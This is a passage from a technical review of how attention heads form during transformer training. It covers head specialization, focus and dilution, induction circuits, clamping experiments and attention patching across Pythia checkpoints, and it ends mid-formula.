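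### Comparison with models that see fewer positions

An attention map can look right while the model makes no use of it, as the edited N-back models showed. Yüksel and colleagues therefore also followed the model's predictions. They trained further transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens, and compared their predictions with those of the full model throughout its training. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

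$$\sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is 0 if the two are identical and grows as they diverge.

The full model's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model, then moved away from them and approached those of the 8-token model, and finally those of the 12-token model. The attention maps showed the same order. Replacing the restricted models with the true formula, with one or two of its groups left out, gave a similar result.

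Yüksel and colleagues concluded that in each stage the model learns both an attention pattern and the value matrix that goes with it. If a head had attended to the relevant positions long before its value matrix was learned, the attention map would have changed well before the predictions did. Baherwani and colleagues saw similar timing in another task, where the attention entropy of two heads dropped during the same steps in which the loss on one part of the answer fell to zero.

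### Why the heads start together and then separate

To explain the order of events, Yüksel and colleagues analysed a regression task with one position per group. It extends the task of Zucchet and colleagues, which has one head and one relevant position. Let $a_{kj}$ be the attention that head $k$ gives to position $j$, and let $V_k$ be its value matrix. The shortfall at position $j$ is the difference between the matrix that the task applies there and the one that the model applies:

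$$R_j = A_j - \sum_k a_{kj} V_k, \qquad \frac{dV_k}{dt} = \sum_j a_{kj} R_j.$$

$A_j$ is zero at irrelevant positions. Each value matrix thus moves towards what is still missing at the positions its head attends to. Shifting attention to position $j$ helps more when $V_k$ is closer to $R_j$, but the usual softmax factor slows the shift while the weight on that position is small.

At the start, the value matrices are zero and attention is uniform, so every value matrix begins to grow towards the same mixture of all the $A_j$, dominated by the largest. When the $A_j$ are unrelated, the benefit of attending to a position is proportional to the square of the scale of its matrix. If each $A_j$ is 1.7 times as large as the next, attending to the first position is 2.9 times as useful as attending to the second and 8.4 times as useful as attending to the third.

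Since this is true for every head, they all shift their attention towards the first position. Yüksel and colleagues call this the competitive phase. They proved that exactly identical heads end up attending only to the first position, each supplying an equal share of $A_1$ (a third, with three heads).

The shortfall at the first position is then zero, while the other two positions still have their full shortfall. Real heads are never quite identical, and they keep a little attention on other positions. A head with slightly more attention on the second position learns a little of $A_2$, which makes attending there more useful for that head. This starts the same feedback as in the single-head equations. As the head fills the shortfall at the second position, attending there becomes less useful for the other heads.

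Small differences between the heads grow at most exponentially, so heads that start a distance $\varepsilon$ apart are guaranteed to stay close for a time that increases with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Making the initial differences ten times smaller therefore adds only a fixed amount to this time.

In the second phase, called cooperative, the remaining heads correct an error that the departing head causes. For example, if the departing head divides its attention equally between the first two positions and its value matrix already contains 0.8 times $A_2$, it wrongly adds 0.4 times $A_2$ at the first position. The other two heads can cancel this if each learns −0.2 times $A_2$. They also take over the departing head's share of $A_1$, so each eventually supplies half of it instead of a third. Their negative $A_2$ terms fade as the departing head's attention leaves the first position.

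Yüksel and colleagues found this correction in a transformer trained on a smaller version of the Markov task. While one head was learning the second group, the value matrices of the other two became negatively aligned with $A_2$. When another head later moved to the third group, the remaining head's value matrix became negatively aligned with $A_3$. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the stages alone, because other mechanisms could also produce the stages.

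The proofs cover the stages separately, and the proof for the second stage assumes that one head has already begun to differ in the right direction and never returns to the first position. In simulations of the regression task, the simplified equations closely followed the full ones once restarted at the beginning of each stage. The comparison with the transformer is only qualitative, because the transformer has a different loss and learns on a different timescale.

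### Identical heads, equal influence and small datasets

If small differences allow the heads to separate, removing those differences should prevent that. Yüksel and colleagues tested this in a reduced model without layer normalisation, a residual stream or a feed-forward network. They initialised the value matrices to zero and drew the initial attention parameters at random from between $-u$ and $u$. Smaller values of $u$ slowed learning. At $u = 0$, the three heads started identical and stayed that way, and the model learned only the first pattern.

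They also varied the ratio between the scales of the three matrices. At a ratio of 1.5 the model learned in three clear stages, and at 1.3 the stages partly overlapped. When all three matrices had the same scale, the model learned in only two stages. It learned one pattern first, determined by chance, and then the other two together.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a separate theory, for a task in which one token in each sequence contains a signal and the rest are noise. The heads first moved together towards the average signal. They then separated along the signal's other directions, starting with the strongest and learning equally strong ones at the same time. The delay before they separated grew with the logarithm of the vectors' dimension, because random initial vectors are less aligned with the signal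 in higher dimensions.

With ordinary softmax attention, however, each head in that model responded to a combination of directions rather than to a single one. Surplus heads also hurt performance somewhat, because a softmax head still adds noise to the output when it has nothing relevant to attend to. The heads had no value matrices of their own, and the model averaged their outputs. Whether each head learns a single pattern may therefore depend on the architecture and the task.

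In the Markov task, the model learns groups of positions in order of influence rather than distance. When Yüksel and colleagues made the farthest group the most influential, the model learned it first, and the stages were generally easier to see. The stages also appeared with plain SGD, with two layers and with new sequences at every step. When the groups overlapped, it was unclear which positions mattered most, and models with three and four heads learned the patterns in different orders.

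When the training set was below certain sizes, the model with the best validation loss had gone through fewer stages, and its predictions resembled those of a model with a shorter context. With 600 sequences, the model concentrated on the first two groups and gave the third very little attention, even after its value matrices had begun to fit noise in the training data. The third group still influenced the next token in these sequences, but it received little attention because the model had little data to learn from. An attention map alone therefore cannot show that a position is irrelevant.

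### Focus on a common token, then dilution

A head that leaves the first group loses a pattern it has already formed, but other heads keep that pattern. In a model with only one head, concentration can weaken without another head to maintain it. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Focus and Dilution* that this weakening happens repeatedly while a one-layer model learns a simpler Markov chain.

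In this chain, the next token depends only on the current one. With a fixed probability it repeats the current token, and otherwise it is drawn at random, with some tokens more likely than others. The model has one head and no positional encoding, so it can select positions by which token they hold but not by how far back they are. To predict well, it should attend to positions that hold the same token as the current one. With uniform attention, however, a token that fills 75 per cent of the positions gets 75 per cent of the attention, whatever the current token is.

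| Stage | Parameters | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Condensation | Token vectors and output weights line up along one direction | Stays nearly uniform |
| 2. Focus | Query and key matrices grow | All tokens attend more to the most common token |
| 3. Dilution | Vectors of the rarer tokens shrink | Rarer tokens attend less to the most common token |
| 4. New direction | Vectors of the rarer tokens leave the shared line | The model begins to distinguish the rarer tokens |

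The first stage resembles the start of training in the regression models, where the output weights also move before attention does. The direction that emerges depends on how common each token is, and the most common token gets the longest vector. When the query and key matrices start to grow, they follow this direction, which makes the most common token score highest for every query.

The reversal comes from the token vectors. During the second and third stages they all lie on one line, so a single number $\gamma_i$ describes each of them. The attention score that token $i$ gives token $j$ is then

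$$s_{ij} = \eta\, \gamma_i \gamma_j,$$

where $\eta$ measures the strength of the query and key matrices. Chen and colleagues proved that, near the state where attention starts to grow, a weighted difference between the common token's $\gamma$ and that of the others increases exponentially. The common token's vector therefore grows while the others shrink.

As a made-up example, let $\eta = 1$, and let $\gamma$ be 2 for the common token and 1 for a rare one. When the rare token is the query, the common token scores 2 and the rare token scores 1. This gap of 1 gives each occurrence of the common token about 2.7 times the weight of each occurrence of the rare one. If the $\gamma$ values change to 2.2 and 0.2, the gap falls to 0.4 and the ratio to about 1.5, although $\eta$ has not changed. When the common token is the query, the same change raises the gap from 2 to 4.4, so the common token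 attends even more strongly to itself.

This feedback reduces the loss because the focus helped only for the common token. A rare token is usually followed by another copy of itself, so attending to the common token makes the prediction worse.

At the end of the third stage, the model can distinguish the common token from the rest but can't tell the rarer tokens apart. According to the analysis, training could get stuck there if the rarer tokens were all equally frequent. Even a slight difference in their frequencies makes this state unstable, at a rate proportional to the difference, and the token vectors then spread out in a new direction. Initial differences between heads have the same function in the experiments of Yüksel and colleagues.

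### Evidence from Markov data and text

Chen and colleagues trained the model on a chain of four tokens that made up 75, 19, 5 and 1 per cent of the sequence in the long run. Between steps 350 and 550, attention to the most common token rose for every query. Afterwards that token attended more to itself, while the others attended to it less and their vectors shrank, as the theory predicts. The cycle then began again with the second most common token. The mathematical analysis covers only one cycle. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the cycle repeats because, once the model has learned the most common token, the remaining ones form a smaller version of the same problem.

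They also trained the simplified model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. In a six-token sequence from WikiText, the attention of the word "continue" became more diffuse, then concentrated on a whitespace token, which is very common, then spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. A five-token sequence from TinyStories showed a similar pattern. In both datasets, the vectors of many tokens shrank for a time, occasionally including those of the most common ones. These attention patterns are individual examples from a one-layer model with one head, and the researchers did not alter the attention or the token vectors to test the mechanism.

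In these experiments, attention moved away from a token that was merely common, and in the Markov task it moved towards the token that determines the prediction. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect a head that attends to the right position to stop doing so later. But the focus stage shows that attention entropy can fall during training while a rare token's attention moves to the wrong position.

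*JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had already predicted that attention would first become sparse and then spread out again, but for a different reason. In its theory, a head first learns the tokens that occur most often with the query and learns the less frequent ones later. In one-layer models trained on WikiText, attention entropy fell and then rose, as predicted. In deeper models, only the top layers showed a similar curve.

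The reversal also depended on the learning rate. At a high rate, attention became extremely sparse. The runs in which it spread out again had the lowest validation loss. In saved checkpoints of Pythia and OPT, another family of public language models, the fall and rise in entropy were less pronounced.

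## Associative recall: finding the relevant position by its content

In associative recall, the model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys as a query, and has to answer with the value that came after that key. The distance to the right value changes from one sequence to the next, whereas in N-back, moving-window sums and the Markov task, the relevant positions always lie at the same distances from the current one. A fixed diagonal in the attention map therefore can't solve associative recall.

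### How two layers solve the task

Zucchet and colleagues give the example "YI AX UR ZY CA", with the query "Z". The answer is "Y", because the fourth pair is "ZY". Keys and values come from the same alphabet and are paired anew in each sequence, so the model can't memorise which letters belong together.

The target is position 8, which holds the correct "Y". Before any attention layer has run, the vector there contains only the letter "Y" and its position. A head in a single layer can find the earlier "Z" at position 7, but it can only pass on "Z" from there, because it can't identify position 8 as the one paired with "Z".

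A two-layer model solves this by copying each letter one position forward. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds the previous letter to the current position's residual stream.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Y | I | A | X | U | R | Z | Y | C | A | Z |
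| Copied from the position before | none | Y | I | A | X | U | R | **Z** | Y | C | A |

In the second layer, an induction head compares the query "Z" with the copied letters in the bottom row. Only position 8 matches, so the head attends there and copies the letter "Y" to the output. The two heads form an induction circuit.

The previous-token head needs only a position term that peaks at distance 1, and the induction head needs only a content term. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a model with one head per layer and found this division in its weights. In two-layer N-back the comparison gives the answer directly, whereas in recall it only determines where to attend, and the model must still copy the value.

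*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) tested transformers on a version of associative recall with several queries per sequence. Two-layer transformers solved it, but one-layer transformers failed however wide they were. Adding a convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens much as a previous-token head does, let one-layer transformers solve it. Without the convolution, the one-layer model still showed a drop in loss like the one that accompanies induction heads in two-layer models, so the loss curve alone doesn't show whether an induction circuit has formed.

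### A plateau at 50 per cent

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened during training to study how the circuit forms. Each sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a query image of one of the two characters. In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the right answer is 0. They drew the labels at random for every sequence, so the model had to read them from the context.

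The model has two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward networks. In the main experiments it learned from 50 characters and five labels. Its accuracy first settled at about 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among all five labels, because it had learned to divide its probability equally between the two labels in the sequence. This requires copying labels but not choosing between them. The loss then fell suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. The model also did well on new characters and on combinations of labels that were missing from the training data, so it had learned a general procedure.

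To follow attention, Singh and colleagues measured each head's induction strength, which is the query's attention weight on the right label minus its weight on the wrong one. For "A 0 B 1 A" this is

$$a_{5,2} - a_{5,4}.$$

Induction strength ranges from −1 to 1. A head that splits its attention equally between the two labels has a target weight of 0.5 but an induction strength of 0, because its attention does not help to choose between them.

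Induction strength rose as the loss fell. It rose in all eight heads of the second layer, but by very different amounts. It rose first and highest in Head 3, followed by Head 1.

### Why removing one head at a time misled

A common way to test whether a head matters is to remove it from the trained model. Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other head had almost no effect. By this test alone, none of the heads would seem important.

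Singh and colleagues then did the reverse, removing every second-layer head except one. The model got 98 per cent of the sequences right with only Head 3 and 75 per cent with only Head 2. It generally did better when the remaining head had greater induction strength. The heads therefore duplicate each other's work, and the seven weaker ones can together replace Head 3.

The model could learn the task without this duplication. When trained with only one second-layer head active from the start, it reached near-perfect accuracy whichever head that was, though the sudden improvement came later. Extra heads speed up learning, even if most are unnecessary afterwards.

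The first layer has redundancy too. Each of its three previous-token heads can support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The other five first-layer heads evidently supply the content of the values that the second layer copies, a role that isn't visible in the induction heads' attention maps. When Singh and colleagues removed the output of these five heads but kept the second layer's attention weights fixed, accuracy fell to 34 per cent, worse than guessing between the two labels. Removing the three previous-token heads under the same conditions left accuracy at 99.85 per cent, because their main function is to direct the second layer's attention.

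Correcting the attention weights did not make every head reliable either. One of the weaker heads, on its own, reached only about 71 per cent accuracy even with all its attention placed on the right label.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Such edits show what a finished model depends on, but not what delayed its learning. To investigate the delay, Singh and colleagues used clamping: they held a chosen internal quantity at its ideal value from the first training step while the rest of the model learned. If the plateau disappears, the clamped part was contributing to the delay.

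A simple model shows why several parts may have to be clamped at once. Suppose three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ must multiply to 1, and training reduces the squared error:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc).$$

Each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ receives almost no training signal while the other two are small. If all three start at 0.01, they take about 98 units of time to reach 0.5. With $c$ clamped at 1, $a$ and $b$ take about 4. With both $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1, $a$ takes 0.7, and the loss falls smoothly from the start. Singh and colleagues analysed a version with vectors in place of numbers, which behaves the same way. The feedback is like that between attention and output weights in the regression task, but with three quantities instead of two.

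They then clamped parts of the real circuit, using a model with only Head 3 active in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one first-layer head | Copying forward, matching, copying to the output | Much the same |
| Previous-token attention and copying forward | Matching, copying to the output | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
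| Second-layer attention on the right label | Copying to the output | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copying to the output | Previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying to the output | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential fall |

From these runs, they identified three parts: the previous-token step, matching the query to the copied images, and copying the label to the output. Matching and copying the label each improve smoothly when the other parts are in place. The sudden change comes from having to learn the parts together. Earlier accounts concentrated on the first two parts and often treated copying to the output as easy.

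Supplying the previous-token pattern may have made so little difference partly because the sequences are short. With uniform attention, the first label already gives half its attention to the image before it, and the second label gives a quarter, so a perfect pattern can strengthen these signals only two- and fourfold. In a list of 32 pairs, the last value would start with 1/64 of its attention on its key, so supplying the pattern might save much more time. But learning slowed severely when Singh and colleagues forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, probably because some of those heads normally help copy labels.

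Supplying the second layer's attention removed the plateau, much as supplying the correct attention map had for Gopalani and Hu's moving-window sums. Singh and colleagues supplied attention patterns and other activations directly rather than freezing trained weights. When they instead froze a trained first layer, the second layer learned much faster if both layers had the same random initialization. Layers from different runs store information in different directions of the residual stream, which supports the objection to Gopalani and Hu's test with a frozen feed-forward network.

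When Singh and colleagues clamped second-layer attention to be perfect throughout training, copying improved smoothly. When they instead trained normally and supplied the same attention only to measure the loss at each checkpoint, the loss still dropped suddenly. The checkpoint test alone would suggest that copying is learned abruptly, but in the normal run copying could not improve until the other parts provided a useful signal.

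They also clamped a head's attention entirely to the wrong label. The model again learned smoothly, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. Some of their models trained with only two possible labels learned this solution without clamping. These models, like the one-layer N-back models that attended less to matching targets, show that a head can be useful even when its attention moves in the unexpected direction.

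The three parts also help explain why the circuit forms later on some data sets. Increasing the number of characters slowed matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the sudden improvement in the full model, so the loss curve alone would not have shown which part had slowed.

### Why longer lists take so much longer

With only two pairs per sequence, these experiments can't show how the plateau depends on the length of the list. Zucchet and colleagues varied it in a four-layer transformer with feed-forward networks. They counted the training steps until accuracy reached 5 per cent and found that the results closely followed

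$$0.55 \times (\text{vocabulary size})^{0.79} \times (\text{number of pairs})^{2.25}.$$

Doubling the vocabulary therefore makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it about 4.8 times as long. They suggest that the exponent for pairs is much higher than the exponent for sequence length in the regression task because two interdependent attention patterns have to form. They suggest that vocabulary size has a weaker effect because residual connections already do most of the processing that each token needs.

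The attention weights fit this explanation. Attention from each value to its key rose only in the third layer, and attention from the query to the correct value rose only in the fourth. Both rose at the same time as accuracy, so the model went through one sudden change instead of a separate one in each layer.

Muşat and colleagues derived a similar dependence on length in a simplified two-layer model. They reduced the circuit to three numbers, which measure the strength of previous-token attention, matching, and copying to the output. If all three start at zero, they grow in a fixed order.

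1. Copying to the output comes first. Uniform attention returns an average of everything in the list, including the right value, so copying it already reduces the error a little. With $N$ pairs, this signal is proportional to $1/N$, and copying takes a time of order $N$ to develop.
2. Matching comes next. The untrained first layer gives every value a faint trace of the earlier letters, and among the values, the one directly after a key has the strongest trace of it. Both this trace and the right value's share of the output shrink as the list grows, so the signal for matching is proportional to $1/N^2$.
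3. Previous-token attention comes last. Once matching and copying are in place, it has a strong signal and grows quickly.

The total time is of order $N^2$, close to the measured exponent of 2.25. The theory also seems compatible with the observation that both attention patterns form together, because previous-token attention follows matching so quickly that the two could look simultaneous in a plot. But the proof assumes that only these three numbers can change, that the inputs are perfectly distinct, and that the query always refers to the last pair. In simulations, removing all the model's other parameters barely changed the course of learning and made it slightly faster.

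### Repetition and the most frequent value

Repetition shortens the plateau, as in the regression task. Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the queried pair within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, even when they tested the model on sequences without repetition. Asking about two particular letters more often across the data set made learning up to twice as fast.

However, a model learns a shortcut when pairs repeat too often within sequences. In "ZY AX ZY CA", with the query "Z", the value "Y" appears twice and the other values once. A model can answer correctly by choosing the most frequent value, without using the query. This doesn't require concentrated attention, because a head that attends equally to all the values gives "Y" the largest total weight. The shortcut fails when every pair appears only once.

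Models trained with heavy repetition reduced their training loss quickly but did poorly on such sequences until very late in training, when their test accuracy began to rise. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this late improvement to the few training sequences without repetition, on which the shortcut still caused errors.

Other shortcuts do produce sharp attention on the right position. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed sequences in which a trigger token appears twice and the model must repeat the token that followed it the first time, which is the answer. In their training data, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If each gap has two tokens, the second trigger is at position 7 and the answer is at position 4. If the second trigger is at position $T$, the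 answer is at $(T+1)/2$, so a head can find it by position alone.

They studied a one-layer model whose input at each position already includes the previous token, so it needs no previous-token head. After one large training step on the value matrix and one on the attention scores, the model's choice of strategy depends on how varied the gaps are. If $q_\ell$ is the share of sequences with gaps of length $\ell$, the relevant quantity is

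$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

$R$ is 1 if all gaps have the same length, and about 0.14 if each gap is equally likely to have any length from 10 to 19. When $R$ is below a threshold inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers, the model matches the trigger and handles new layouts correctly. When $R$ is above a second threshold of the same order, the model relies on position and fails on some new layouts. Varying the gaps spreads the positional signal over many positions, and a larger set of triggers spreads the matching signal over many tokens.

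### When the strategy changes but the attention stays

In the experiments with handwritten characters, random labels forced the model to use the context. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), each of 12,800 characters instead kept the same label throughout training. The correct character-label pair still appeared in every training sequence, so the model could either read the label from the context or remember it.

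Testing the model on sequences with the two labels swapped distinguished the two strategies. Early in training, the model mostly gave the label paired with the query character in the context, as an induction circuit would. Much later, it gave the label it had learned for that character. It still needed the context, though, and performed barely above chance when the right label was missing from it. The model had learned to find the remembered label among those present and copy it.

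This change happened mainly in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. The second layer's weights had little effect. Replacing them at each checkpoint with those from the end of training didn't change when the model switched strategies. The induction heads still found a label and copied it, but their input from the first layer now led them to a different label when the two labels were swapped. On ordinary training sequences, both strategies lead to the same label, so high attention on it doesn't show which one the model is using.

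## Language models across checkpoints: moving later attention into earlier models

Since ordinary text often has no single right attention pattern, Baherwani and colleagues took their reference patterns from later in the same training run. They found the first Pythia checkpoint that answered a prompt correctly, then copied its attention maps into the checkpoint before it, which had answered wrongly. Copying the maps of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement.

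### Finding the first correct answer

The experiment used ten training runs at each model size (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Nine of the runs at each size come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). Each run has its own random seed, which determines the starting parameters and how the training text is divided into batches. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the starting parameters, but the batches could also cause them.

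Each task is a single prompt. In the copying task, the model reads a string that ends in "9" and then the same string without its last token, so the correct next token is "9". A run has learned the task if "9" is the most likely next token at the final checkpoint.

A binary search then finds the first success. It tests the middle checkpoint, continues in the later half if the model fails and in the earlier half if it succeeds, and repeats. Eight tests are enough for 154 checkpoints, provided the model never loses the ability once it has it. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed that this assumption held. It could easily have failed, because van der Wal and colleagues report that two of the 410-million-parameter runs had sudden rises in loss and drops in accuracy.

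Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, while all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size first succeeded at very different times, though larger models succeeded earlier on average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) had found a similar split among models of the same size. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group depending on the seed.

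In the run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of "9" stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. For most of training, checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Late in training this gap is less than 1 per cent of the run, but between steps 1,000 and 2,000 the amount of training doubles, so a rise that looks instantaneous there may have been fairly gradual.

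### Patching the later attention maps

The patching test has four steps.

1. Run the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and save every head's attention map.
2. Run the same prompt through the previous checkpoint, but replace one head's map $A$ with its later map $A'$. The head's output changes from $AV$ to $A'V$, where $V$ contains the earlier checkpoint's own values. All later layers also keep their earlier parameters.
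3. Record how much the right token's probability changes, and repeat this for every head.
4. Set aside the heads that have begun to attend more to the first token, rank the rest by their effect, and patch the top 16 together.

Patching more heads raised the correct token's probability further, so no single head was responsible for the improvement. The earlier checkpoint's values and later layers could evidently already produce the correct answer when given the right attention. This agrees with the regression task, where the output weights start learning first and attention finishes last. But Baherwani and colleagues did not try combining the later checkpoint's values with the earlier checkpoint's attention, so the test doesn't show that attention was the only part limiting the model.

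A patched attention map reflects the training of the lower layers as well as the patched head, because the head computes its attention from their outputs. In associative recall, for example, supplying the induction head's attention largely removes the need for the previous-token head. The test therefore shows that the earlier model attended to the wrong positions, but not that the patched head's own query and key matrices caused the error.

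The measured effect is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the 16 heads with the largest effects on a prompt and then measured their joint effect on the same prompt. A stricter test would choose the heads using some prompts, patch them on others, and compare the result with patching 16 heads chosen at random.

| Task | Prompt | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string, then the same string without its last token | Nearly uniform attention turned into previous-token and copying patterns |
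| In-context repetition | A word split into "atten" and "tion", then "atten" again | Appeared early, even in small models |
| Pattern completion | A numbered list that needs its next number | Larger models learned it sooner |
| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Often missing in most runs, even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) |

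In the last task, the answer is "Mary". Before the model succeeded at this task, one of the selected heads gave considerable attention to "John" from the final position. Afterwards, the head gave most of its attention to "Mary".

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the same task with 70 prompts and found much more regular timing. Heads that copy the right name appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, or roughly between steps 1,000 and 4,000, in Pythia models of different sizes. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned at a speed closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model.

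Tigges and colleagues compared the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", whereas Baherwani and colleagues required "Mary" to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. A small model can therefore score "Mary" above "John" and still fail the stricter test.

### Heads that begin attending to the first token

Many heads in language models give much of their attention to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports sinks even in small models and on random sequences of tokens. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), sinks help a model avoid mixing too much information between positions.

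Sinks complicate comparisons between checkpoints because they also form during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, counted heads whose attention to the first token was at least 30 times a uniform baseline. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of such heads rose from 10.9 per cent after about 6 billion tokens to 46.1 per cent after 80 billion and 57.8 per cent at the end. In OLMo 1B, another public model, it jumped from 7 to 70 per cent between two of the checkpoints Xu sampled. When a head becomes a sink, its attention entropy also falls.

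Baherwani and colleagues found many sinks among the heads with the largest patching effects, especially at early checkpoints. They excluded every head whose attention to the first token increased for all queries in the prompt, not just the fully formed sinks, because other heads were still turning into sinks.

The filter left only about 120 to 270 of the 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter model, depending on the run, judging by the overlap that Baherwani and colleagues expect between randomly chosen sets of heads. The remaining heads had interpretable patterns and a measurable effect, but the results don't show how much of the full change between checkpoints came from the excluded heads.

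The heads that first make a task possible may not be the ones that perform it later. In Xu's Pythia model, the earliest and final sets of induction heads shared only a third of their combined members. One of the two strongest early heads had almost dropped out of the set by the end, while others had joined it. The attention sinks, by contrast, never reverted. Tigges and colleagues also saw heads change roles while the model's overall method for identifying the indirect object stayed the same.

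### A sparse linear map with a known pattern

Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial tasks so they could study attention where the right pattern is known. In one, the sparse linear map, the model reads 16 random bits and then produces 16 output bits. A fixed matrix determines which three input bits each output depends on. The output is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. For instance, if the three inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0.

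Finding only two of the three inputs doesn't help predict the answer, because both answers remain equally likely without the third. Partial progress therefore helps even less than it does with moving-window sums.

The model had one layer and eight heads. Its total loss fell in a series of drops separated by long plateaus. Separating the loss by output bit showed that each drop came from learning one row of the matrix, and different seeds learned the rows in different orders. Between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, for example, the two heads whose attention entropy fell with the loss went from roughly uniform attention to jointly attending to the inputs for one row.

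Baherwani and colleagues then added a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions in every head, much as Gopalani and Hu had multiplied the attention weights. With eight relevant inputs per output, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the added constant, but solved the task in under 1,000 steps with it. Once the model attended to the correct positions, it needed little training to learn to determine whether the number of ones was odd.

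Very sparse and very dense patterns were easy to learn. With one relevant input, the model only has to copy a bit. With all 16 relevant, uniform attention provides the number of ones, which determines the answer. Patterns that used about half the inputs were hardest; there are 12,870 ways to choose eight inputs from 16, compared with 560 ways to choose three. With 32 inputs, the models failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps at almost every level of sparsity except the two extremes.

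### Cellular automata and longer contexts

In the other task, the model reads successive states of a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells. A rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. With four colours, a rule is a table with 64 entries. Each sequence follows one of 256 rules, and the model has to infer which one from the earlier states.

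In a row of $S$ cells, the model needs to attend to the three cells that are $S-2$, $S-1$ and $S$ steps back from the position where it makes its prediction, except at the edges. The main experiments used sequences of 16 states, which is 64 tokens for rows of four cells and 4,096 tokens for rows of 256.

Four-layer models learned smoothly on short rows and more abruptly on longer ones. The plateau lasted longer as rows grew, and no model made progress within 10,000 steps on rows of 512 cells. When Baherwani and colleagues biased attention towards the three relevant cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row size.

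Longer rows increase both the distance to the relevant cells and the number of competing positions. Adding states to the sequence adds competing positions without moving the relevant cells further away. This also lengthened the plateau in most cases, which suggests that competition matters independently of distance. But in very short sequences, extra states initially helped, probably because they gave the model more evidence about the rule. Changing the number of rules usually did not affect the plateau.

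### More heads, more layers

Adding heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training searches for patterns separately in each head, so more heads make finding the right one more likely. In the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues, extra heads slightly lengthened the plateau. But that task has one relevant vector per sequence, while the linear map has a different pattern for each of its 16 outputs, so there are more patterns for extra heads to learn.

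Head size also matters. At a fixed total width of 128, a model with 128 heads of size 1 still learned the linear map quickly. The same split made learning much slower on cellular automata, perhaps because such small heads can't carry enough information about the rule. More layers helped with cellular automata when there were many rules, but models with eight or twelve layers failed to learn the linear map at all within 10,000 steps.

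These results suggest one reason why larger Pythia models learn the prompts earlier, but they can't establish it because the larger models differ in depth and width as well as in number of heads.

MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions using a learned matrix that is the same for every input instead of attention, learned the linear map about ten times faster than the transformer. It did worse on cellular automata, where it has to learn the same local pattern separately for every position.

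Training on artificial sequences can also speed up later learning from text. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models on either sequences of matching brackets or a kind of cellular automaton, then on 10 billion tokens of web text. In all four seeds, these models developed in-context repetition earlier than models without the initial training, but that training did not consistently help pattern completion.

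### Attention by lag in GPT-2

Another approach is to average a head's attention over many positions. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models and borrowed their measurements from research on human memory. When people can recall a list in any order, they tend to follow one item with another from nearby in the list (the contiguity effect). They also tend to remember the last items well (the recency effect).

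To look for similar effects in attention, Mistry and colleagues gave the model 500 common tokens in random order and then repeated the whole list. A lag curve shows how strongly a head attends from a token in the second copy to positions around the same token in the first. For a list of length $N$, its value at lag $l$ is

$$C(l) = \frac{1}{N-2|l|}\sum_{t=|l|+1}^{N-|l|} s_{N+t,\;t+l},$$

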